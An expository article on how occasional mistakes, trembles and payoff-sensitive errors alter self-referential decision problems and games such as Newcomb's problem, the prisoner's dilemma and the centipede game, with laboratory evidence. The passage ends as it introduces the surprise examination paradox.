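# How occasional mistakes change decision problems in which an agent is predicted, copied or reasons about itself

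## Plans, mistakes and problems that refer to the agent

Decision theory studies how an agent (anything that chooses among options, such as a person, firm or program) should choose when the results depend partly on things outside its control. Game theory covers cases where those things include other agents' choices. Most standard results in both fields assume that an agent works out the best action and then carries it out without error, but real agents sometimes make mistakes. In everyday problems, a small chance of error usually makes the expected result slightly worse without changing which choice is best. It can have a much larger effect when the outcome depends on what somebody expects the agent to do, because it also changes what they should expect.

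Take a small game. Ann and Ben sit in separate rooms, each with a green button and a red one. If both press green, each gets $10; otherwise nobody gets anything. Suppose Ann is certain that Ben will press red. She gets nothing whichever button she presses, so she has no reason to avoid red, and if Ben is equally certain about her, neither has he. Two flawless players can stay on red forever, each predicting the other correctly. Now let Ben's finger land on the wrong button once in a hundred tries. Green is suddenly worth 10 cents to Ann on average, and red is still worth nothing. If her own finger is just as unreliable, aiming at green brings her 9.9 cents and aiming at red a tenth of a cent. Red was an acceptable answer for flawless players and is a bad one for slightly clumsy players, and it stays bad however rare the slips become, as long as they can happen at all. (Game theorists have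 built a test for solutions on this idea, trembling-hand perfection.)

### The agent that always carries out its plan

A plan, or policy, is a rule that fixes what the agent will do in every situation it may meet. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, write it as a function that takes the whole history of what the agent has done and perceived and returns its next act. A plan therefore covers even situations that the agent never expects to reach. This matters because a slip, an act that differs from the one the agent chose or planned, can take the agent into such a situation.

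The idealised agent computes the best plan without limits and always carries it out. Economists call a similar agent the "rational man". Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, lists the assumptions behind the name: he knows every option open to him, can rank them all, calculates without limit or mistake, and does not change his choice when the options are redescribed in logically equivalent words. These assumptions concern working out what to do. A further assumption, usually left unstated, is that the agent does what he has chosen to do, and a slip is a case where he doesn't. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, takes it as understood that whoever chooses to bring something about does bring it about, but adds that choosing and bringing about are different things.

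In a self-referential decision problem, the outcomes depend on a prediction, copy, simulation or proof of the agent's own choice. A predictor may foresee the agent's plan (what the agent intends to do) or its act (what it does, including any slips). The distinction doesn't matter for an idealised agent, which never slips, but for an agent that does, predicting the plan and predicting the act can lead to different payoffs.

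### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this type, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the usual version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the agent will take both.

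| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected outcome, given that the act is done. It uses the ordinary conditional probability of a state S given an act A, which is P(S and A) divided by P(A). The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the expected values for an agent who is 95% confident in the predictor. Taking one box is worth 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000. EDT therefore favours taking one box, as it would with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

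Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. The money is already in the box or it is not, and the agent's choice cannot change that. If q is the agent's probability that the money is there, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000q and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000, so CDT recommends taking both for every value of q.

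Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years without agreeing. One-boxers point out that they leave rich. Two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. They also ask the agent to imagine a well-meaning friend who can see into the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether or not the million was there. Defenders of CDT can concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box. They would still hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes, so on their view the best plan and the best act are different.

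Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, thinks the stalemate comes partly from the lack of a standard for comparing the theories, and proposes using the average payoff if somebody could set the decision theory of a whole population. Let Δ be how much switching from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor predicts two-boxing. If the agents have correct beliefs about the population, and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, CDT earns more when Δ is below 0.001 (1,000/1,000,000), and EDT earns more when Δ is above it. Δ is zero if the predictor uses only age and schooling, which a change of decision theory can't affect, and close to 1 if the predictor can read how the agent decides. This result shows where the two sides disagree, but it doesn't refute two-boxers, who were asking about the act rather than the policy of a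 population.

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a similar structure when the players resemble each other. Two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 1 more if the other defects. Under CDT, both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. They also defect under EDT if their choices are unrelated. But if each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 under EDT and defecting is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. Cooperating is better whenever this confidence is above 5/7, about 71%.

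By Gaifman's measure, a 5/7 chance of matching is a correlation of about 0.43 between the two choices. It is easy to overestimate how often real resemblance produces a correlation this strong, because being alike does not by itself produce any. Gaifman's example is a pair of identical coins tossed in separate rooms. Over many tosses they will show heads about equally often, but the result of one coin's toss is no evidence about the other's.

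### Four models of error

Writers on these problems have several different things in mind when they let an agent go wrong.

A tremble is a mistake in which an agent chooses one act but does another, with a small fixed probability ε. This probability doesn't depend on how bad the consequences are. If a plan is worth V when it goes right and W when it goes wrong, its expected value for the trembling agent is (1 − ε)V + εW, so a plan with a disastrous W can be worse than one with a lower V and a less harmful W.

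Payoff-sensitive errors become rarer as they become more expensive. The usual formula is the logit rule. If u(a) is the value of act a, the agent takes a with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where the sum runs over all available acts b. The number λ measures precision: at λ = 0 the agent picks at random, and as λ grows its behaviour approaches that of the idealised agent. With two acts whose values differ by d, the chance of taking the worse one is 1/(1 + exp(λd)). At λ = 1 a mistake that costs 1 happens 27% of the time, one that costs 2 happens 12% of the time, one that costs 5 happens 0.7% of the time, and one that costs 10 happens about once in 22,000 choices. The expected loss therefore falls as the stakes rise, from 0.27 when the mistake costs 1 to 0.0005 when it costs 10. For a trembling agent with ε = 0.05 it rises over the same range, from 0.05 to 0.5. The rule has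 odd consequences in the prisoner's dilemma, where a logit player with λ = 1 cooperates by mistake 12% of the time with a partner who is sure to cooperate and 27% of the time with one who is sure to defect, because kindness to a defector is the cheaper mistake.

An agent explores when it deliberately takes an act that does not look best, in order to learn something or to keep every act possible. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, include a version of this in their definition of rationality for an agent that faces a sequence of decisions. Their agent considers many hypotheses, each with a recommended act and a promised reward. It may keep rejecting a hypothesis whose promised reward exceeds the agent's own estimate, but only if it keeps trying the recommended act and the total shortfall of actual rewards below promised rewards on those trials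 grows without bound. Unlike a tremble, exploration is part of the plan, so anyone who can read the plan can foresee it, or at least its frequency.

An ε-optimiser is an agent that may fall short of the best available value with every act, but never by more than ε. Tětek and colleagues define the value of an act to include everything that follows from it, with later rewards discounted. Here ε is an amount of value, whereas for trembles it is a probability. In the prisoner's dilemma, an ε-optimiser with ε = 1 may always cooperate with an opponent who is certain to defect, because it loses only 1 by doing so, but it cannot cooperate with one who is certain to cooperate, because it would lose 2. Tětek and colleagues concede that a spread of errors, with large ones less frequent, might be more realistic than a strict limit. They suspect that their long-run results would be much the same for a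 range of such models, but they have not shown it.

| Model | Source of the deviation | Chance of an error costing 1 | Chance of an error costing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tremble, ε = 0.05 | Accident | 5% | 5% |
| Logit, λ = 1 | Accident, rarer when costly | 27% | 0.005% |
| Random exploration, 5% of the time | The agent's own plan | 5% | 5%, unless the plan spares costly acts |
| ε-optimiser, ε = 1 | Left open | Anything from 0 to 100% | 0 |

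(The table assumes two available acts, and that random exploration means trying the worse one.)

All of these differ from randomising on purpose. A player of rock-paper-scissors who rolls a die is doing exactly what she planned. Gaifman points out that somebody who decides to toss a coin has already made the choice, and the toss only implements it. A plan to do B with probability 5% and a 5% tremble towards B produce the same statistics, but the planner could set the probability to zero, while the trembling agent cannot change it. Exploration may also use dice, but an exploring agent gives up some expected reward now to gain information or keep an act possible, whereas the rock-paper-scissors player gives up nothing.

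Limited computing power is also different from a tendency to make occasional mistakes, although both are called bounded rationality. The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term, wanted to replace the economic man who calculates everything with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. One of his models was satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the example of somebody who wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with three stars and breakfast. She may turn down an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and then book a mediocre one at the top of her price range. This is not a slip, because she followed her procedure exactly. An agent with unlimited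 computing power could still slip when carrying out its choice, for example because its hands are shaky.

The ε-optimiser is the awkward case because its definition limits the size of the shortfall but doesn't specify the cause, which could be limited computation or false beliefs about the world. Tětek and colleagues prove that a perfect maximiser whose estimates of value are off by at most ε is a 2ε-optimiser with respect to the true values, because it may overrate one act by ε and underrate a better one by ε.

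### When the agent knows its own choice

In self-referential problems, an idealised agent that never makes mistakes is often harder to analyse than one that occasionally does.

Gaifman shows the trouble with a puzzle he calls the Irrational Man. Adam can take one box containing $10, or two such boxes for $20. Mr. Z., a perfect reasoner whom Adam trusts completely, promises him a further $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, so Adam decides to do that to earn the bonus. But if taking one box earns the bonus, it is rational, and Mr. Z. owes him nothing. Adam then switches to two boxes as the irrational option, and the same argument applies. Whichever option he picks, the other then looks better. Tossing a coin does not help, because if tossing is the rational way out, it also forfeits the bonus, and Adam would have done better to take the sure $20.

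The problem has the same structure as the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", and Gaifman's remedy resembles the logician's. Z.'s promise cannot serve as a reason while Adam is deliberating, so Adam should ignore it and take both boxes. Onlookers can still judge afterwards whether the condition held. If Adam took one box on a whim, he would get the $100, which would probably surprise him.

In a second puzzle, which involves a predictor, Eve is deciding whether to lend money to Clive. She values repayment with interest at 13, repayment without interest at 7 and loss of the money at −16, against 0 for not lending. Her own probabilities for these outcomes (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) favour the loan. Cassandra, an expert with a good record, gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and also predicts that Eve will lend the money anyway. If Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8 and her own 0.2, the loan has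 an expected value of −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing makes Cassandra's prediction about Eve false, which lowers Cassandra's weight to, say, 0.7. The loan is then worth +0.36, so Eve should lend. Lending makes the prediction true, which raises Cassandra's weight again, so Eve should refuse.

Gaifman blocks both loops with the acyclicity principle, under which an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the options but not, in any essential way, to the agent's own choosing among them. He exempts signalling, as when somebody meets a friend at the airport so that the friend will know she chose to come. The principle implies that a deliberating agent should not estimate how likely it is to choose each option. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn had reached similar conclusions. Levi held that deliberation ends once an agent knows what it will choose. The principle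 also rules out a popular argument for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, that two rational players must choose alike and should therefore both cooperate. That argument uses the player's own choosing as a premise. It also undermines itself, since a player who is sure that the other will cooperate does better by defecting. Gaifman nevertheless favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He argues that after enough trials in which one-boxers found the million, an agent can no longer sincerely maintain that the choice has no bearing on what is in the box.

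If an agent ignores the rule and knows its own choice, EDT cannot evaluate the acts the agent will not choose. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take both boxes. The probability that it takes one box is then zero, and so is the probability that it takes one box and finds the million. To get the probability of finding the million given that it takes one box, EDT has to divide the second probability by the first, which gives 0/0. The expected utility of taking one box is therefore undefined. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out this problem in *Embedded Agency* for agents that reason about themselves as part of the world. Gaifman observes that the probabilities of the acts do not matter when an agent maximises expected utility, because only the probabilities conditional on each act enter the sum, but he adds in passing that he assumes the acts' probabilities are positive. That assumption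 fails for an idealised agent that has finished predicting itself.

More computing power would not remove this difficulty, which Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish from ordinary intractability with two examples. In the first, an agent chooses between 0.6 for certain and the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π. If it cannot compute the digit, it has a practical problem that a big enough computer would solve. In the second, a program chooses between option a₀, which is worth 1/2 for certain, and option a₁, which is worth 1 if the program, run on this very problem, chooses a₀, and 0 otherwise. No program can both know every logical truth, including its own output, and always pick the better option here. If it chooses a₀, then a₁ is worth 1 and it should have chosen a₁. If it chooses a₁, then a₁ is worth 0 and it should have chosen a₀. Their learning agent, which is not all-knowing, settles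 on a₀. It cannot go on rejecting the hypothesis "take a₀ and expect 1/2", because it gets 1/2 every time it tests it, and it gets nothing whenever it takes a₁.

CDT avoids the undefined quotient because it uses the probability that a state would hold if the agent were to act in a certain way. The philosopher James Joyce has argued against Levi that a deliberating agent may then have probabilities for its own acts without harm. But CDT still needs an account of what would happen if the agent did what it certainly will not do. Mathematicians have also extended probability theory to allow conditioning on events of probability zero; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists infinitesimal, lexicographic and primitive conditional probabilities among the options. Sjölander answers a related worry about circularity by separating the agent's model, which exists before the act and helps to cause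 it, from the facts. That seems right, but if everybody in a population takes the same act, the true conditional expectation for the other act still has no cases to average over. Gaifman and Levi would keep an agent's knowledge of what it will do out of its deliberation, which is awkward for a program that can work this out by reading its own source code.

Errors also make the quotient defined, since an agent that sometimes slips or explores gives every act a positive probability. The quotient's value then depends on the errors. Suppose two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma above, both planning to defect and each cooperating by mistake 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, a copy that cooperates should expect its twin to cooperate with probability 0.01, so cooperating is worth 0.03 and defecting 1.04. If a single fault always affects both copies at once, a copy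 that cooperates can be sure that its twin does too, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. As the error probability ε shrinks towards zero, the value of cooperating goes to 0 if the mistakes are independent but stays at 3 if they are shared.

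## The centipede game, the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and the surprise examination

Whether mistakes are independent or have a common cause also matters when one player moves several times, as the centipede game shows in a simple form. Robert Rosenthal introduced the game in 1981, and its name comes from a later version with 100 moves. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. Passing increases the total payoff, but if the opponent then stops, the player who passed gets slightly less than she would have got by stopping herself.

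Here is a version with three moves.

| Move | Who moves | Payoffs if the game stops here (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2, 0 |
| 2 | Ben | 1, 3 |
| 3 | Ann | 4, 2 |
| Nobody stops | | 3, 5 |

Backward induction solves a finite game from its last move back to its first. At move 3 Ann prefers 4 to 3, so she stops. Ben foresees this at move 2 and prefers 3 to 2, so he stops. Ann foresees that at move 1 and prefers 2 to 1, so she stops at once. Ann gets 2 and Ben gets 0, although both would do better at either of the last two outcomes.

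Suppose that every planned stop turns into a pass with probability ε, independently at each move. If Ben passes, Ann will stop with probability 1 − ε, which leaves him with 2, and pass by accident with probability ε, which gives him 5. Passing is worth 2 + 3ε to him on average, which is more than the 3 he gets by stopping only if ε is above 1/3. Ann faces the same bet at move 1. By passing, she loses 1 if Ben stops and gains at most 2 if he slips, so passing is better for her only if his chance of slipping is above 1/3. At ε = 0.05, passing is worth 2.15 to Ben and about 1.15 to Ann, and both still plan to stop. Making the game longer in the same pattern would not change this, because each extra move offers the same bet.

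A 5% chance that Ann is a habitual passer, who passes at every turn, has a larger effect than a 5% chance of a slip. Suppose that nobody slips. If an ordinary Ann always stopped at move 1, a pass would show Ben that she was a habitual passer. He would then pass too, expecting 5, and an ordinary Ann could exploit him by passing once and stopping at move 3 for 4. So stopping at once is no longer her best plan. But she can't always pass at move 1 either, because Ben would then learn nothing from her pass, would still put the chance of a habitual passer at 5%, and would stop.

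The equilibrium lies between these two plans. An ordinary Ann passes at move 1 with probability 2/19, about 10.5%. This raises the overall frequency of passing at move 1 to 15%, and a third of those who pass are habitual passers. That share makes Ben indifferent between stopping and passing. He passes a third of the time, which makes an ordinary Ann indifferent as well.

### Trembling-hand perfection

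In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed a test for equilibria that assumes players make independent slips. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's plan is a best response to the other players' plans, but this barely restricts planned moves at points the game never reaches. In the three-move game without habitual passers, Ann stops at once in every Nash equilibrium, and Ben may plan to pass with any probability up to 1/3 because his turn never comes.

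Selten's test, which the game with the green and red buttons illustrated, makes every move possible. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) first defines an ε-perfect equilibrium, in which every option has positive probability and any option that is not a best response has a probability of at most ε. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that ε-perfect equilibria approach as ε shrinks to zero. Every finite game has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, and all such equilibria are also Nash equilibria.

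In the centipede game, the result depends on whether players make mistakes when choosing a whole plan or at each separate move. Suppose Ann, choosing a whole plan, may pick "pass, then stop" or "pass twice" by mistake. If she picks the first twice as often as the second, she will pass again after a third of her accidental passes, and Ben has no reason to stop. Selten excluded this by assuming that mistakes occur independently at each move, as though a different agent acted for the player every time. Ann's first pass is then no evidence about her next move, so Ben expects her to stop and stops before she can.

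Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) gives the same answer for a different reason. It requires a worse mistake to be at most ε times as likely as a less serious one. Passing twice is a worse mistake for Ann than passing once, so almost everybody who passes by mistake at move 1 will stop at move 3.

In Selten's version, unexpected moves are accidents, and a player who makes one is as reliable afterwards as before. This assumption is sensible after one unexpected move, but harder to accept after several in a long game. A player with ε = 0.01 would pass five times in a row by accident only once in ten billion tries, so almost any other explanation would be more likely, including that she habitually passes.

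### What a supposedly impossible move should teach

Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) derives backward induction without trembles. It proves that play follows backward induction in a game of perfect information, where each player sees all earlier moves, if the players' rationality is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Capretta's *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* proves the theorem again in the proof checker Coq, so the dispute is about the theorem's assumptions rather than its logic.

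The theorem assumes a strong form of rationality, which Aumann calls substantive, in which a player would act rationally at each of his moves, even those he knows the game will never reach. Critics object to including the unreached moves. Ann stops at move 1 because of what Ben would do at move 2. But if she passed, she would have done something that common knowledge of rationality rules out, and Ben might then have no reason to keep believing that she will be rational at move 3.

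Ken Binmore questioned backward induction in 1987, arguing that rational players would not necessarily keep to it after somebody had deviated. A few years later, Philip Reny argued that after certain moves the players' rationality can no longer be common knowledge, so a theory of the game cannot assume common knowledge of rationality throughout. Cristina Bicchieri's *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* goes further and says this assumption makes the theory inconsistent at some points, though it also argues that backward induction doesn't need the assumption. Włodek Rabinowicz defends backward induction for a class of games in *Grappling With the Centipede*, but acknowledges the objection that a long run of irrational play might weaken a player's disposition to be rational, as well as other people's confidence in it.

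Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, replied with a proof that needs rationality only at the moves players actually reach. The three-move game above is one of Aumann's examples, with 1 subtracted from each of Ben's payoffs. Suppose that common knowledge of rationality allowed play to reach move 3. Ann would stop there, because 4 is more than 3. Ben would have known this when he passed at move 2, so he would have knowingly chosen 2 over 3. That would make him irrational at a move he had reached, so play cannot reach move 3. If move 2 were the last move play could reach, Ann would likewise have knowingly chosen 1 over 2 by passing at move 1. Play therefore ends at move 1.

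The result requires players to use what they learn during the game, and Aumann gives an example in which it fails if rationality depends only on what they know at the start. In that example, Ben doesn't know whether Ann will pass at move 1 and stop at move 3, or stop at move 1 when she would have passed at move 3. Before the game, he therefore cannot be sure that stopping at move 2 is better than passing, so his plan to pass counts as rational, and both players pass. Aumann warns that the area is "very tricky" and admits he has gone wrong in it more than once.

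The 1998 proof avoids appealing to what players would do at unreached moves, but only by making a pass impossible. If Ann passes anyway, Ben knows that some part of the supposed common knowledge was false, but the proof doesn't help him work out which part. She may have slipped, she may habitually pass, or she may think that he does. So Binmore could accept the theorem and keep his objection. Robert Stalnaker had proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction, and Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, showed that Stalnaker's result and Aumann's are both correct because they interpret "if the player were to reach this move" differently.

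*A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) gives a minimal condition for backward induction: each player must know that the players are rational at later moves, but need not know that they were rational at earlier ones. This is close to Selten's assumption about trembles. It allows any number of irrational moves in the past, as long as nobody expects more. That may be a good rule for dealing with an agent whose errors are independent, but rationality alone does not seem to require it.

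### Reputation in a game with a known end

Backward induction has an equally bleak result for the prisoner's dilemma when two players repeat it a known number of times. With the same payoffs as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects), both defect in the last round, since no later rounds remain to be affected. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. If nobody knows which round is the last, the argument cannot start. Chow (1998) notes in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox* that in every Nash equilibrium both players defect in every round. Independent slips make no difference at any value of ε, because defecting gives a higher payoff in a single round whatever the other player does, and a slip is no evidence about later rounds.

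David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt is enough to change this. In their model, one player believes there is a small probability δ that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. They proved that in equilibrium there is an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects, and that this limit depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If the limit were 30 rounds, both players would cooperate in at least 70 of 100 rounds, or at least 970 of 1,000.

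A rough calculation shows why. Suppose Ann believes that Ben plays tit-for-tat with probability 5% and, in the worst case, otherwise defects in all n remaining rounds. If she cooperates until he defects and then defects to the end, she earns 3n against tit-for-tat and n − 1 against the defector. If she defects throughout, she earns n + 4 and n. The cooperative plan is better on average if 0.05 × (2n − 3) > 1, which requires at least 12 remaining rounds. If Ben is not a tit-for-tat player, he can work this out too. Defecting would reveal this to Ann, and both of them would then defect to the end. With many rounds left he does better to imitate tit-for-tat, so Ann has even more reason to cooperate than in the worst case.

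Lengthening the centipede game has a similar effect. If the payoffs continue in the same pattern, stopping at move 4 gives (3, 5), stopping at move 5 gives (6, 4), and so on. In the three-move game, Ben was willing to pass at move 2 if 1/3 of the Anns who had passed were habitual passers. In the five-move game, 1/9 is enough, because an ordinary Ann may pass again at move 3 to keep Ben thinking she might be a habitual passer. In the seven-move game, the share falls to 1/27, which is less than the 5% of Anns Ben believed were habitual passers at the start.

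| Moves in the game | First passes with independent 5% slips | First passes with a 5% chance of a habitual passer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 15% |
| 5 | 5% | 45% |
| 7 | 5% | 100% |

Whether players cooperate depends on the kind of irrationality as well as its probability. If the tit-for-tat player is replaced with one who cooperates unconditionally, cooperation disappears again, because Ann can defect against such a player without losing anything later, so an ordinary Ben gains nothing by imitating one. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that, with a suitable choice of the unusual type, a long enough finite game can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than he could guarantee himself. The model of Kreps and his co-authors therefore explains how players can cooperate in a game with a known end, but it doesn't predict that they will until someone specifies what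 kind of unusual player they think they might face.

### Stopping rates in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reports the first centipede experiment, in which two pots of money doubled with each pass. In the four-move version, the pots began at 40 cents and 10 cents, and whoever stopped the game took the larger one. If both players passed to the end, the first got $6.40 and the second $1.60. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes the procedure. The 138 subjects were students from Caltech and Pasadena City College, who played for cash over networked computers. Each first mover met each second mover only once, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner. Only one of the 138 stopped the game at every opportunity. One player went home with $75,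 while stopping at once in all ten games would have earned $7, including $3 for turning up.

The table shows how often players took the money when they reached each move, over 281 games of each length. It also shows the rates from two statistical models, as corrected in McKelvey and Palfrey's erratum (2015) to *Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games*. (The observed rate for the fifth of six moves follows from the number of games that reached the next one, since the printed table repeats the rate for the fourth.)

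| Move | Four moves: observed | Quantal response | With 4% habitual passers | Six moves: observed | Quantal response | With 3% habitual passers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 25% | 9% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 2 | 38% | 32% | 31% | 7% | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 64% | 68% | 78% | 22% | 24% | 9% |
| 4 | 75% | 94% | 94% | 53% | 48% | 54% |
| 5 | | | | 73% | 84% | 87% |
| 6 | | | | 85% | 98% | 93% |

Given how others played, passing earned more on average than taking, except at the last move. In the four-move game, a first mover who passed and planned to take at her next turn could expect about $1.06 instead of 40 cents, and a second mover who did the same could expect $1.40 instead of 80 cents. Even at the third move, passing had an expected payoff of $2.18, compared with a certain $1.60 for taking, because a quarter of the second movers who reached the last move passed, giving up $1.60 each.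 Only these last passes were clearly mistakes for somebody who cared only about money. The pattern persisted at higher stakes, where the teaching site EconPort gives a first-move stopping rate of 15%.

McKelvey and Palfrey first explained the results by a small chance that the opponent was an altruist, which gave selfish players a reason to imitate one. They tested this with a game in which the total money never grew. The game began with two equal pots, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot to the larger one. An altruist should stop that game at once, since the first split is the fairest and passing creates no money. More than half the games still went past the first move, though all ended early.

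Their next model, quantal response equilibrium, has no altruists. Every player follows the logit rule, under which mistakes that lose more are rarer, and values each option by assuming the others follow the rule too. In the four-move game the best-fitting precision is λ = 1.70, with payoffs in dollars. At the last move taking is worth $1.60 more than passing, so the player takes 94% of the time. At the third move, the 6% chance of a last-move mistake raises the value of passing to about $1.15, but taking is worth $1.60, and the player takes 68% of the time. At the second move passing is worth $1.26 and taking 80 cents, so taking is now the mistake, and the player makes it 32% of the time. At the first move, the chance of later mistakes raises the value of passing to $1.06, compared with 40 cents for taking, and the player takes 25% of the time.

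A model in which players follow the equilibrium with a fixed probability and otherwise choose at random, regardless of what an error costs, did much worse. Its best fit put that probability at zero, meaning that everyone always chose at random. Quantal response also predicts too much stopping at the first move and too little passing at the last, and it needs a much lower precision for six moves (0.61) than for four. Adding 3% or 4% of habitual passers improved the fit considerably. Palfrey told the magazine in 1994, "You don't have to hypothesize altruists or other extraneous factors", and that seems right for the constant-total game. For the games with growing pots, the data suggest both that costly errors are rare and that a few people pass out of habit or kindness.

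People tend to stop earlier as they repeat the game. The Caltech games grew shorter during each session, and *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010) finds the same trend in a reanalysis. A replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), found that play shifted towards early stopping somewhat faster. The evidence on expert reasoners conflicts. In 2009 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that chess players stopped at the first move more often against other chess players than against students, as they should if they expect chess players to make fewer mistakes. Two years later Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that chess players who played each other passed much as students do.

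### Experiments and models of 2025 and 2026

If people pass because they expect others to err, changing the errors they expect should change how long they keep passing. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, tested this by having the same subjects play six centipede games in three formats. Subjects decided move by move in the first, stated in advance what they would do at every move in the second, and named only the move at which they would stop in the third. Standard theory predicts no difference, but the format can change how often a random player passes. In the three-move game, Ann passes at move 1 half the time if she tosses a coin at each turn, but two-thirds of the time if she picks at random from the plans "stop at 1", "stop at 3" and "never stop". Opponents who allow for random players should therefore expect more of them to pass in the third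 format, and pass more themselves.

The results roughly matched the prediction. In all six games, play ended later when subjects only named a stopping point. The other two formats, which give a player choosing at random the same odds at each move, differed significantly from each other in only one game. The best-fitting model combined payoff-sensitive errors with levels of reasoning, in which each player believes everyone else reasons less deeply and revises this belief during the game. The model predicted the direction of the difference beforehand, which is better evidence than a good fit to old data.

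In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) asked which ways of reasoning would spread if successful players had more imitators. In their simulated populations, some players stopped as early as possible, some aimed for the largest payoff without thinking about the opponent, and the rest reasoned a few steps with errors, which could be neutral or lean towards later or earlier stopping. Under strong selection, reasoners whose errors leaned towards later stopping became the most common, and immediate stopping never took over. Deep reasoning also declined, although it carried no penalty, because each further step carried forward and enlarged earlier errors. In an earlier model by David Rand and Martin Nowak, in which players follow fixed plans without error, immediate stopping won under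 strong selection. The newer result surely depends on which strategies are included and on pots that double with every pass.

In *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025), some players wrongly believe that an opponent stops with the same probability at each of his moves, so they take an early pass as a sign that he will pass again. Selten's independent trembles rule out this inference.

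Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, builds such inferences into the equilibrium. Players choose both their probabilities of passing and how strongly one pass is linked to the next. In a three-move game much like the one above, immediate stopping is still an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the first player passes, the second passes with probability 16/21, and the first then passes again half the time, for average payoffs of 8/3 and 3. Immediate stopping is the only equilibrium if the temptation to stop at the last move is large enough or the players' total payoff is constant. The link is the weak point, because a player who changes her plan also changes how her opponent behaves, even though he has changed nothing himself. A defender of backward induction would reply that this is a different game.

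Researchers have also begun to test language models on the centipede game. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses six-move games and records the probabilities that a model gives to taking and passing at each move, which yields a full plan rather than the path of one game. Backward induction recommends stopping at once in both versions of the game, but only one version ends in an equal division, which encourages players to go on.

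### The surprise examination

Backward induction can also go wrong when applied to a prediction. A teacher tells a class that there will be a surprise examination one day next week, Monday to Friday, meaning that the students will not know the evening before that it is coming. The students argue that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening they would know. With Friday excluded, they would know by Wednesday evening about an examination on Thursday, so it can't be on Thursday either. They exclude every day in this way and stop worrying. The examination takes place on Wednesday, and they are all surprised.

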